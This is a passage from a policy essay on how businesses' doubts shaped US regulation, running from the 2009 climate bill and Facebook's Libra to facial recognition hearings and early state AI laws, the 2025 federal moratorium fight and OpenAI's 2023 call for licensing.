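Representatives Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, based their climate bill on the plan, as Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reports. The bill would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it by 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009.

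Democrats voted for the bill by 211 to 44 and Republicans against it by 168 to 8, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. The bill would have failed if four of those eight Republicans had voted no. But after two and a half years of lobbying by some of the largest companies in America, fewer than one in twenty House Republicans supported it.

Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that the bill's supporters had assumed business leaders could bring Republican votes. The Senate record supports this criticism. In 2003, before USCAP existed, a cap-and-trade bill from the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman lost by 43 to 55, with six Republicans in favor. By July 2010, although business support had grown, the later bill's sponsors could not find one Republican to vote for it.

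The Senate bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. Democrats and their allies had lost their 60th seat in a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010, and some of their own members opposed the bill. Ben Nelson of Nebraska, for example, opposed charging companies for carbon emissions. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was the only Republican who had publicly considered voting for a climate bill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate Democrats forced to accept much slimmer energy bill*. Graham withdrew in May, citing disagreements over offshore drilling and the Democrats' decision to take up immigration.

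In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the bill without holding a vote. WBUR's *Senate Democrats Abandon Comprehensive Energy Bill* (2010) reported that Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, had spoken encouragingly about a narrower plan covering only electric utilities, but that this plan could not reach 60 votes either.

By then the business coalition had weakened. Roll Call's *Three Commercial Giants Depart U.S. Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reported that BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar had left in February. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it still wanted a mandatory federal law, but that the bills favored foreign refineries over American ones and ignored the benefits of natural gas. The departures probably did not kill the bill, since Republicans had opposed it almost unanimously eight months earlier.

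Skocpol gives more weight to changes within the Republican Party. Conservative Tea Party activists confronted members of Congress at public meetings in the summer of 2009, and opponents ran advertisements claiming that the bill could cost each family up to $3,100 a year. Few people could judge such claims. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what cap and trade meant. Republican politicians who had once been open to cap and trade, including Mitt Romney, had turned against it. A company's endorsement might have reassured Republican senators about costs, but it could not protect them from conservative primary voters.

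Supporters of the bill often blame the recession instead. It surely hurt, but Congress passed health reform during the same recession. Skocpol thinks health reformers succeeded partly because they organized unions and community groups across the country to press wavering Democrats. The climate campaign spent more money, but mostly on negotiations in Washington and television advertisements. This difference explains why Democrats did not fight harder for a cap, though even a much better campaign might not have won any Republicans.

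### Sincere and strategic support

The companies may not have wanted the bill as much as they said. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, explain how a company can move from opposing a rule to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. They distinguish a company's preferences from its public position, which they argue depends on whether the rule would be profitable and whether political pressure for it is strong.

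| | Little pressure for limits | Strong pressure for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits would hurt the company | Opposes them | Supports them strategically |
| Limits would help the company | Stays out of the dispute | Supports them sincerely |

Political pressure can move a company from opposition to strategic support. The company may fear a harsher rule, an activist campaign, or being the last in its industry to object. Jim Rogers, who ran Duke, compared this pressure to a parade forming in Washington, where an executive can be walked over or get in front and pretend to lead. Strategic support is fragile because the company still dislikes the rule and can return to opposing it when the pressure eases.

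In this account, a company's support becomes sincere when its interests change. An earlier policy may have pushed it to invest in cleaner equipment, or a new technology may have become cheap enough to replace the old one. A company that already faces strict rules abroad may also want its rivals at home to face them.

Vormedal and Meckling divide American climate politics into three periods. In the first, until about 2005, the big polluters were almost united in opposition. In the second, as Congress debated cap and trade, they mostly offered strategic support. American Electric Power, which generated 84% of its electricity from coal, backed a cap as long as it came with generous free permits. Exelon's support was sincere because it generated more than 90% of its electricity from nuclear power and expected a gain equal to 36% of its operating income.

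Sincere support for regulation grew from 2013. The utility Dominion cut coal from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017, and in 2016 it defended President Obama's limits on power-plant emissions in court. American Electric Power still relied on coal for about 70% of its generation and opposed those limits as "too much too soon." General Motors responded more to political pressure. It supported President Trump's attempt to relax fuel-economy rules, then withdrew that support shortly after he lost the 2020 election.

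Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, had taken a harsher view of the 2009 campaign. He found that companies mobilized mainly to preserve the status quo, and joined the coalition to shape a law that might be inevitable. Their other memberships support his finding. Many USCAP companies also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which opposed climate legislation. The Chamber alone spent $145 million on lobbying in 2009. A company could therefore help fund opposition to the bill while working within USCAP to improve it, whereas the environmental groups had to stand by every compromise they made.

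Vormedal answered Grumbach in *A Snowball's Chance in Hell* (Cambridge University Press, 2018). She argued that if the companies had only been pretending, their support should have faded after the bill failed, but it grew. Even ExxonMobil urged Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement. This is good evidence of what companies wanted in 2017, but weaker evidence of what they wanted in 2009. By 2017, oil companies were producing more natural gas and could profit if a carbon price drove out coal. In 2023, Vormedal herself, writing with Meckling, classified most of the big emitters in USCAP as strategic supporters.

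They judge sincerity mainly from a company's assets, so an executive who runs coal plants and really fears climate change would count as strategic. They also call Exelon's support sincere because it expected to profit, which is nearly the opposite of a statement against interest, so a listener should have given its climate warnings less weight. A cap would cost Duke money compared with no regulation, but might save it money compared with EPA rules. Neither company was volunteering for a cost it could easily have avoided, so a skeptical Republican had some reason not to treat their requests as proof of danger.

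### Facebook announces a currency

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced a digital token called Libra. It was to be a stablecoin, a token whose issuer tries to keep its value steady by holding ordinary money or safe assets in reserve. Libra's reserve would consist of bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. An association in Geneva with 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and a Facebook subsidiary, would run Libra.

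Earlier digital currencies had few everyday users, but Facebook had more than two billion. Central bankers worried that a private currency on that scale could spread financial panic across borders, displace national currencies that people did not trust, or help criminals launder money.

| Date in 2019 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Maxine Waters, Democratic chair of the House Financial Services Committee | Asks Facebook to stop development |
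| 10 July | Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve | Tells Congress that Libra should not proceed until Facebook resolves serious concerns |
| 11 July | President Trump | Says Libra will have "little standing or dependability" and that Facebook may need a bank charter |
| 13 September | French and German finance ministries | Say that no private company can claim monetary power |
| 4 October | PayPal | Leaves the association |
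| 8 October | Senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, both Democrats | Warn Visa, Mastercard and Stripe about the risks of taking part |
| 11 October | Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, eBay and Mercado Pago | Leave the association |
| 14 October | The 21 remaining members | Sign its charter |

The partners had been cautious from the beginning. They had signed only nonbinding agreements, and Facebook expected each to contribute at least $10 million later. But none of the well-known payment companies left until politicians and central bankers had been objecting for more than three months.

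Schatz and Brown warned the companies in a letter that if they joined Libra, they could expect close scrutiny of all their payment business. This was a serious threat to Visa, whose existing business was worth far more than anything it could expect from Libra, and Visa left three days later. PayPal had left four days before the letter, so the letter cannot have been the reason, though PayPal knew about the earlier objections.

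These departures are therefore poor evidence that Libra was dangerous. A payment company threatened by its regulators would probably have left even if the currency had been safe. Politicians had helped create the business doubt, so using that doubt to explain the politicians' agreement would be circular.

The agreement between the parties was also shallow. Trump and Waters both disliked the project, but Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, the senior Republican on Waters's committee, warned against making Washington a place where innovation goes to die. House Democrats drafted a bill to keep large technology companies out of finance, but it did not advance.

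### How Libra ended without a law

Facebook lost Libra without Congress banning it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the House in October 2019 not to launch the currency anywhere without the approval of American regulators. In 2020 the Libra Association replaced its main plan with a simpler design, coins tied to single currencies, and renamed the project Diem. It also found a bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar version.

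The association never received approval, and in January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate for about $200 million. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that conversations with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that the reasons were entirely political. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulators never published a formal ruling that would let outsiders check his claim.

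Congress eventually wrote a rule for companies like Facebook, which had renamed itself Meta. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, passed the Senate by 68 to 30 and the House by 308 to 122. Under it, a publicly traded company that is not mainly a financial business can issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all agree. The company must also accept limits on how it uses customers' transaction data.

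This restricts Meta, but Meta can still offer another company's stablecoin in its apps, and the special approval rule does not apply to privately held American companies. Six years after Libra, the parties agreed to limit large technology companies as part of a bill that much of the digital currency industry had lobbied for because it would make stablecoins more respectable.

### Facial recognition and the hearings of 2019

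Police use facial recognition to compare a face in a photograph or video with a database of known people. A false match can lead them to the wrong suspect. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, reported that many programs falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

Microsoft had asked for rules before the parties showed much interest. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to regulate facial recognition, arguing that companies should not decide the limits for themselves. Few investors were as worried. In May 2019 a proposal to stop Amazon selling its program, Rekognition, to governments won only 2.4% of the shareholder vote, although 27.5% supported an independent study of its risks.

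The House Oversight Committee held hearings that May and June. Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who chaired it, and Jim Jordan of Ohio, its senior Republican, were both alarmed, and Jordan called for a "time-out." Mark Meadows, a conservative from North Carolina, told the witnesses that they had found the "sweet spot" between progressives and conservatives. Congress's auditor testified that the FBI could search more than 641 million photographs, many of them from state driver's licenses.

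Democrats talked more about racial bias, and Republicans more about the government tracking people who had done nothing wrong. As with the supersonic airliner, they did not need to share a reason to vote together, but they never had a bill to vote on. Cummings and Jordan had started working on one before Cummings died that October.

### The sales pauses of June 2020

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the country. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules. On 11 June Smith said that Microsoft did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed it.

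By pausing sales, the three companies gave up more than they would have by making a speech, but not much more, because none of them was a leading supplier to the police. Police bought mostly from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected billions of photographs from the internet, and those companies kept selling. Smith himself warned that if responsible companies left the market, others would take their place. The pauses also came more than a year after Jordan's call for a time-out, so they could not have caused the agreement at the hearings.

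Microsoft backed a Washington State law of March 2020 that was milder than many critics wanted. It allowed police to use facial recognition subject to testing, reporting and, for some kinds of surveillance, a warrant. Its sponsor was a state senator who also worked at Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the law because it wanted a moratorium.

Congress had the same disagreement. In November 2019 Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed requiring a warrant for prolonged tracking. In June 2020 a group of Democrats proposed barring federal agencies from using the technology until Congress allowed it. Neither bill reached a vote. The protests had made facial recognition part of a wider argument about policing that sharply divided the parties, which may have made Republicans less willing to join.

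Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Congress has still not passed a general law on police use of facial recognition, and states have written their own, including Colorado in 2022.

### What the ozone treaty had

Only a handful of companies made CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Measurements of the harm were also increasingly clear, and a treaty bound foreign rivals. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every business. The best replacements for coal were still expensive in 2009, and USCAP had not invited the leading wind and solar companies to join. By Vormedal and Meckling's figures, solar prices fell by 88% and wind prices by 69% over the next nine years, too late for the bill. The bill would also have bound American companies before many of their foreign competitors, as ConocoPhillips complained.

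Facial recognition had many suppliers, and the companies that paused had no substitute to offer the police. There was a good way to measure the technology's errors, but that could not settle the argument. A more accurate program makes fewer of the wrongful matches that worried Democrats most, but it is also better at tracking people, which could make the Republicans' problem worse.

Facebook controlled most of the work on Libra, so of the three cases it came closest to having few producers. It is also the exception among the three because the project ended. Regulators could stop it by withholding approval, so neither party had to pass legislation. Police departments, however, could keep buying facial recognition if Congress did nothing. This suggests that the effect of legal inaction can matter more than how many companies express doubts.

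But the threat of regulation was not enough to pass the climate bill. The Supreme Court had given the EPA authority over greenhouse gases, which put pressure on companies much as the Clean Air Act and a court deadline had on CFC makers in 1987. That pressure helped persuade companies to support a cap, but it did not persuade Republicans in Congress, who could try to take away the EPA's authority instead, as many did after the 2010 election. A Republican president had chosen the strong treaty in 1987, so his party's senators could support it without defying their leader. In 2010 a Republican senator who voted for the cap would have given a Democratic president a victory four months before an election.

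## Threatened trades and the first state AI laws, 2019 to July 2025

While Congress held hearings on facial recognition and passed nothing, a few states wrote the country's first laws on particular uses of AI. Threatened trades backed two of these laws. Bail insurers helped draft a 2019 Idaho law on software that scores criminal defendants, and the music business campaigned for a 2024 Tennessee law on imitated voices. No legislator voted against either law on final passage.

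Bail insurers and singers could gain from limits on AI, as railroads could from limits on trucks, so their warnings are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But an old local business often has more allies in state government than a new software company does.

### What state legislators thought in 2021

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) is the most detailed study of these early laws. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to all 7,355 US state legislators. 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

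The parties mostly agreed that AI needed attention. Overall, 65% thought it was better to start regulating right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% supported careful management of AI. The parties disagreed more about police and military uses and about how far the government should go.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
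| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |

Most other Republicans preferred that the government monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves.

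The small sample makes the agreement less certain than the disagreement. It included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is well above that. On whether to start right away, the survey could have missed a ten-point gap between the parties.

Legislators in the survey also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. If the answers followed a bell curve, the typical Republican ranked companies higher than about 84% of Democrats did. The question did not specify which companies, and a Republican who listens to business may still support a rule if the business asking for it is one that AI threatens.

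### Bail insurers in Idaho

Before a trial, a judge may require bail, which the defendant forfeits by failing to return to court. Defendants who cannot afford it often pay a bail company to guarantee the money, and insurers back the guarantee. Risk-assessment software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. If judges use these estimates to release more people without bail, bail companies and their insurers lose business.

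Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the Idaho bill. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, Chaney attributed his interest to news reports that the software could be biased and that its makers kept their methods secret. But Jacobson and colleagues found that Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the bill. The coalition later featured Chaney prominently on its website.

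The first version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), barred the state from using a risk-assessment tool until tests had shown it to be "free of bias." The tool had to predict equally well for people inside and outside legally protected groups, and its errors had to be balanced between the two.

This may have been impossible to achieve. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 defendants in one group would miss court, compared with 20 of every 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 30 would miss court, and 25 in the second, of whom 15 would. In both groups, the label is right 60% of the time and identifies 75% of the people who would miss court. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 60 reliable people in the first group (33%) and only 10 of the 80 in the second (about 13%). If two groups miss court at different rates, no imperfect tool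 that identifies anyone who would miss court can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

On a strict reading, the bill would have banned almost any such tool, which would have suited the bail insurers. Chaney told MuckRock he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones.

Opponents attacked the bias requirement at a committee hearing on 19 February. Representative Hartgen disputed that the tools were biased. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said it would obstruct reform of a bail system that was unfair to people without money.

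Chaney and Clayton then put less emphasis on bias and more on secrecy. Clayton told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The bill narrowly got out of committee, and on 27 February the House adopted Chaney's own amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text.

The new version let courts use the tools but required the data and documents behind them to be public. Defendants could see how the software had calculated their scores, and its makers could no longer withhold this information as a trade secret. This version was much easier to support. According to the Idaho Legislature's record of the bill, the House passed it 66 to 2 on 4 March, with Hartgen in favor. After further amendments, the Senate passed it 33 to 0 and the House 60 to 0, and the governor signed it on 28 March. Republicans had a large majority,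 but Democrats voted for it too.

The bail insurers had allies with different motives. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill, with amendments, because biased tools could keep people of color in jail. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated the bill favorably for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation because it increased public access to information. This resembled Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, except that the ACLU wanted fewer people jailed before trial, while the bail insurers profited when judges demanded bail.

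The insurers probably did more to get the bill written than to get it passed. Jacobson and colleagues report that a computer science professor's testimony was important. An ACLU representative also described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The final law gave the insurers less than they might have hoped for, since judges could still use the software that threatened the insurers' business.

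### Colorado's insurers and police

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill requiring insurance companies to test whether their algorithms discriminated unfairly and to report the results. Insurers were using AI rather than losing business to it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Most of the argument was about racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

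A year later the state passed a law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a group to recommend permanent ones. This was a stronger intervention than the insurance law, but some Republicans voted for it, including outspoken opponents of the earlier law.

The industry's opposition was much weaker this time. Only two witnesses testified against the bill, one from Clearview AI and one from the Security Industry Association, a trade group. Clearview had little lobbying experience, and its customers did not defend it consistently. A representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause on purchases until there were rules and reliable guidance. The director of a police information-sharing group, however, said facial recognition could improve public safety if police used it lawfully.

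The police chiefs' doubt fits the idea of industry skepticism better than the bail insurers' complaint does, because police departments were potential customers and a pause would deny them a tool they might want. Their representative also spoke before the legislature voted. This makes Colorado's 2022 law one of the better examples of users' doubts making a restriction easier to pass.

But the two laws differed in other ways that could explain the votes, and two laws are too few to show which difference mattered most. The insurance law regulated private companies, while the facial recognition law mainly restricted the government, which Republicans in Congress had also wanted to do in 2019. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and none testified on the insurance bill. In the survey, legislators from both parties ranked academics second among the people to consult on AI's ethical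 and social effects. Racial discrimination was only one of several concerns in 2022.

### Illinois and the danger of a pseudo-consensus

In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze videos of their interviews. Members of both parties supported the bill. Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill." Two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce also registered in favor.

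Two years later the legislature took up a bill that went a little further. Employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The bill contained no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican supporter, described it as "dipping our toe in the water." It passed, but small groups of Republicans in both chambers voted against it, and some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses.

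Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus." Both parties can sincerely support a bill but expect opposite things from it. Democrats may vote for a weak rule as a step toward a stronger one, while Republicans may vote for it because it costs companies little, or because it implies state approval of the technology and might make stronger rules seem unnecessary. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that requiring only notice would give employers cover to use AI without preventing discrimination.

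A unanimous vote does not prove that the parties agree about a technology. Idaho's bill narrowly survived committee, then passed unanimously after its most demanding requirement was removed. The vote shows that both parties accepted transparency, but not that they would have accepted a rule keeping a biased tool out of court. Still, the Illinois split was small, and Colorado's Republicans divided over a fairly strong rule, so agreement does not always end when a rule imposes a real burden.

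The study has other limits, several of which Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often a threatened trade asked for a restriction and failed. If bail insurers tried the same thing in a dozen other legislatures and lost, their success in Idaho would be much less impressive. The study also covers only a few states and the years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public.

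Later surveys suggest that ChatGPT changed some officials' minds about regulation without lobbying by a threatened trade. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Local officials do not write state laws, but a 25-point rise among Republicans in a year makes it harder to attribute cross-party agreement after 2022 to lobbying by particular businesses.

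### Tennessee's music business and the ELVIS Act

By early 2024, AI could imitate a singer's voice, and unauthorized fakes of Taylor Swift and Drake had caused controversy. This was a concern in Tennessee, where music supports more than 61,000 jobs and contributes $5.8 billion to the economy, according to the Tennessee Office of the Governor's *PHOTOS* (2024).

A 1984 Tennessee law already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses. The *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, also gave everyone a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized copy of their voice or likeness, or who distributes software whose primary purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. The Act exempts uses such as news, criticism and parody to the extent that the US Constitution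 protects them as free speech.

The Act also lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. Pollstar reported that prosecutors can charge unauthorized use of a voice as a misdemeanor. But the Act imposes few requirements on the companies that make the most capable AI. Its rule on software probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, since imitating one person is not the chatbot's main purpose.

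Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, proposed this law after meeting artists and music industry leaders, Pollstar reported. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, joined Lee to introduce it in January 2024. The singers Natalie Grant and Matt Maher testified for the bill, and a lobbyist from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, also spoke for it. The House passed it 93 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0, according to the RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024). Lee signed it on 21 March, ten weeks after its introduction.

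Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA, said this proved that "there's nothing we can't do" when the music community stands together. Glazier's job was to promote the industry, but the order of events supports the claim that the industry got this law passed, because it asked for the law before the parties agreed on it. It also got a binding rule that it could enforce itself. The bill was easy for legislators to support because it helped a popular local business, extended an existing right and created no new agency.

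The law also did not depend on trusting the industry's judgment about AI, because anyone could listen to a cloned voice and decide whether it was convincing. That was a large advantage over the Idaho bail insurers, who made a technical claim about software that hardly anyone outside the companies could inspect.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress came close to suspending the ELVIS Act and many other state laws. On 22 May the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The provision would have preempted state laws without creating federal rules to replace them. Under special budget rules, the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes.

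Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, championed the moratorium. Some AI company leaders welcomed the idea. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation," according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Sixteen months later, Altman called for the industry to slow down.

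Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal money to suit the budget rules. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version's only penalty for states that regulated AI would have been to bar them from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it also put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected from the start. At a hearing on AI fakes the day before the House vote, she said Congress should not suspend laws like the ELVIS Act until it had passed a federal one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The country singer Martina McBride testified at the same hearing in favor of a federal law against unauthorized imitations.

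Two days later, more than 30 performers' and music groups, from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Gospel Music Association, wrote to the Senate's leaders. In their letter, the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they objected to losing state protections against fakes. They also wanted states to be able to require AI companies to disclose their training material, because otherwise artists might never be able to prove that a company had copied their work. The groups also reminded senators that the arts provide jobs in every congressional district.

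### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some laws that protected children or performers, including the ELVIS Act. Cruz said Trump had called it a terrific agreement.

The exemption may have offered little protection. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out that it covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. An AI company could have argued that a ban on voice cloning placed such a burden. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, told senators on 30 June that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original. Songwriters of North America (2025) also wrote to senators that day to oppose a moratorium.

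That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives," according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She and Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium entirely. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted for removal. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that the Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

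Fewer senators had opposed the moratorium than the lopsided vote suggests. Hours earlier, its opponents had thought it might survive. Once Blackburn changed sides and Cruz withdrew the compromise, Republican senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. The vote added no new restrictions. It left existing state laws in force, and later federal proposals revived the idea of overriding state laws.

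### How much credit the musicians deserve

The best evidence for the musicians' influence is Blackburn, who represented Nashville and talked repeatedly about singers and songwriters. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), she devoted most of her remarks to the ELVIS Act. She also gave the opposition a prominent Republican leader, and without her defection Cruz might have had enough votes.

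But the other speakers at that event had broader worries. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, mentioned the ELVIS Act and then turned to companies accused of using AI to fix the prices of meat and rent. Washington State has no music center like Nashville, but its attorney general, Nick Brown, also had several laws to defend. He was concerned about fake political advertisements, fabricated sexual images and harm to children.

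Many state officials also had an interest in keeping their powers. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. Their opposition let a Republican senator oppose the moratorium without appearing to side with Democrats. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their states' AI laws and that some worried about losing internet grants.

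Parents who appealed to senators were another influence. They included Megan Garcia of Florida, who was suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Republican voters had also shown little sign of wanting a moratorium. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, had found that April that majorities of both parties favored strict regulation.

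Blackburn could not have won alone. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so even if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, they needed at least four Republicans. If the only serious objection had come from the music business, the compromise's exemption for the ELVIS Act, though flawed, should have gone a long way toward settling the matter. But unions, children's advocates and state officials kept objecting, and the compromise collapsed. Musicians probably helped determine who led the revolt and when it succeeded, but the governors and attorneys general had enough reasons to oppose the moratorium without them.

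### Would these trades support rules on catastrophic risk?

Some AI researchers and executives worry about catastrophic risk, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. Protecting a trade from one use of AI does little to reduce this risk, because a dangerous model might never be used to imitate a singer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release would not help voice actors, because the model could pass every test and still put thousands of them out of work.

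The groups that fought the moratorium also did not present themselves as opponents of powerful AI. The performers called developments in AI exciting in their letter, and Skrmetti wanted America to be "AI dominant." They were concerned about consent, payment, fraud and child safety, all of which lawmakers could have addressed without limiting how capable AI becomes.

A trade with a narrow complaint is also easy to satisfy separately. Cruz tried this with the exemption for the ELVIS Act, and a better-written exemption might have worked. Fox News later reported that SAG-AFTRA had praised Trump's AI policy for its protections for human creativity. This suggests how a government could win over performers without doing anything about catastrophic risk, although the union's praise for one part of the policy does not mean it supported the rest.

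Their interests partly overlap with those of safety advocates. Limiting how quickly companies build more capable models would give a threatened trade more time before AI can do its work, whether or not its members believe in the danger. Performers who want training data disclosed to protect their copyrights could support the same bill as researchers who want to know whether a model has learned from dangerous material. Both groups also need governments to have the power to regulate AI. The moratorium would have blocked state laws on catastrophic accidents as well as those on cloned voices, so the musicians, who had never asked for safety laws, helped preserve the states' ability to pass them.

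Such an alliance could bring votes, but it would add little evidence that the danger is real. A songwriter knows when an AI company has copied a song, but has no special knowledge of whether the company's next model could escape control. The alliance also might not last. Jacobson and colleagues expect disrupted industries to adapt or even disappear over time, and a record company that starts earning license fees from AI developers would have a reason to want those developers to grow.

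## Insurers, investors and AI companies voice doubts, 2023 to August 2026

Singers and bail insurers wanted protection from AI, while the companies that build AI, pay for it or insure its users had other doubts. Between May 2023 and August 2026, these companies' actions often did not match their words. Some developers asked for regulation and then fought the bills that would have imposed it. Insurers said less but withdrew some of their cover. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in those years, and the toughest federal restriction came from the Commerce Department, which was worried about security.

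### Altman asks for licensing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for AI models above some threshold of capability, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

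Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them," though he had been a senator in 2007, when DuPont, General Electric and others asked Congress to limit carbon emissions. Still, his surprise was genuine and affected the hearing, and members of both parties seemed receptive. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, two other Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters of a new federal agency for AI. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that included licensing, but it did not become law.

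This is one of the few cases where a developer clearly asked for a policy before a similar cross-party proposal appeared. The request was only weakly against OpenAI's interest, because a license can keep out new rivals and OpenAI was then the leading company. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other corporate witness, opposed regulating the technology itself. She asked instead for rules on risky uses of AI, for example by requiring impact assessments and disclosure to consumers.

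Two years later, Altman told another Senate hearing that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). By then, OpenAI had opposed one state's attempt to write binding rules.

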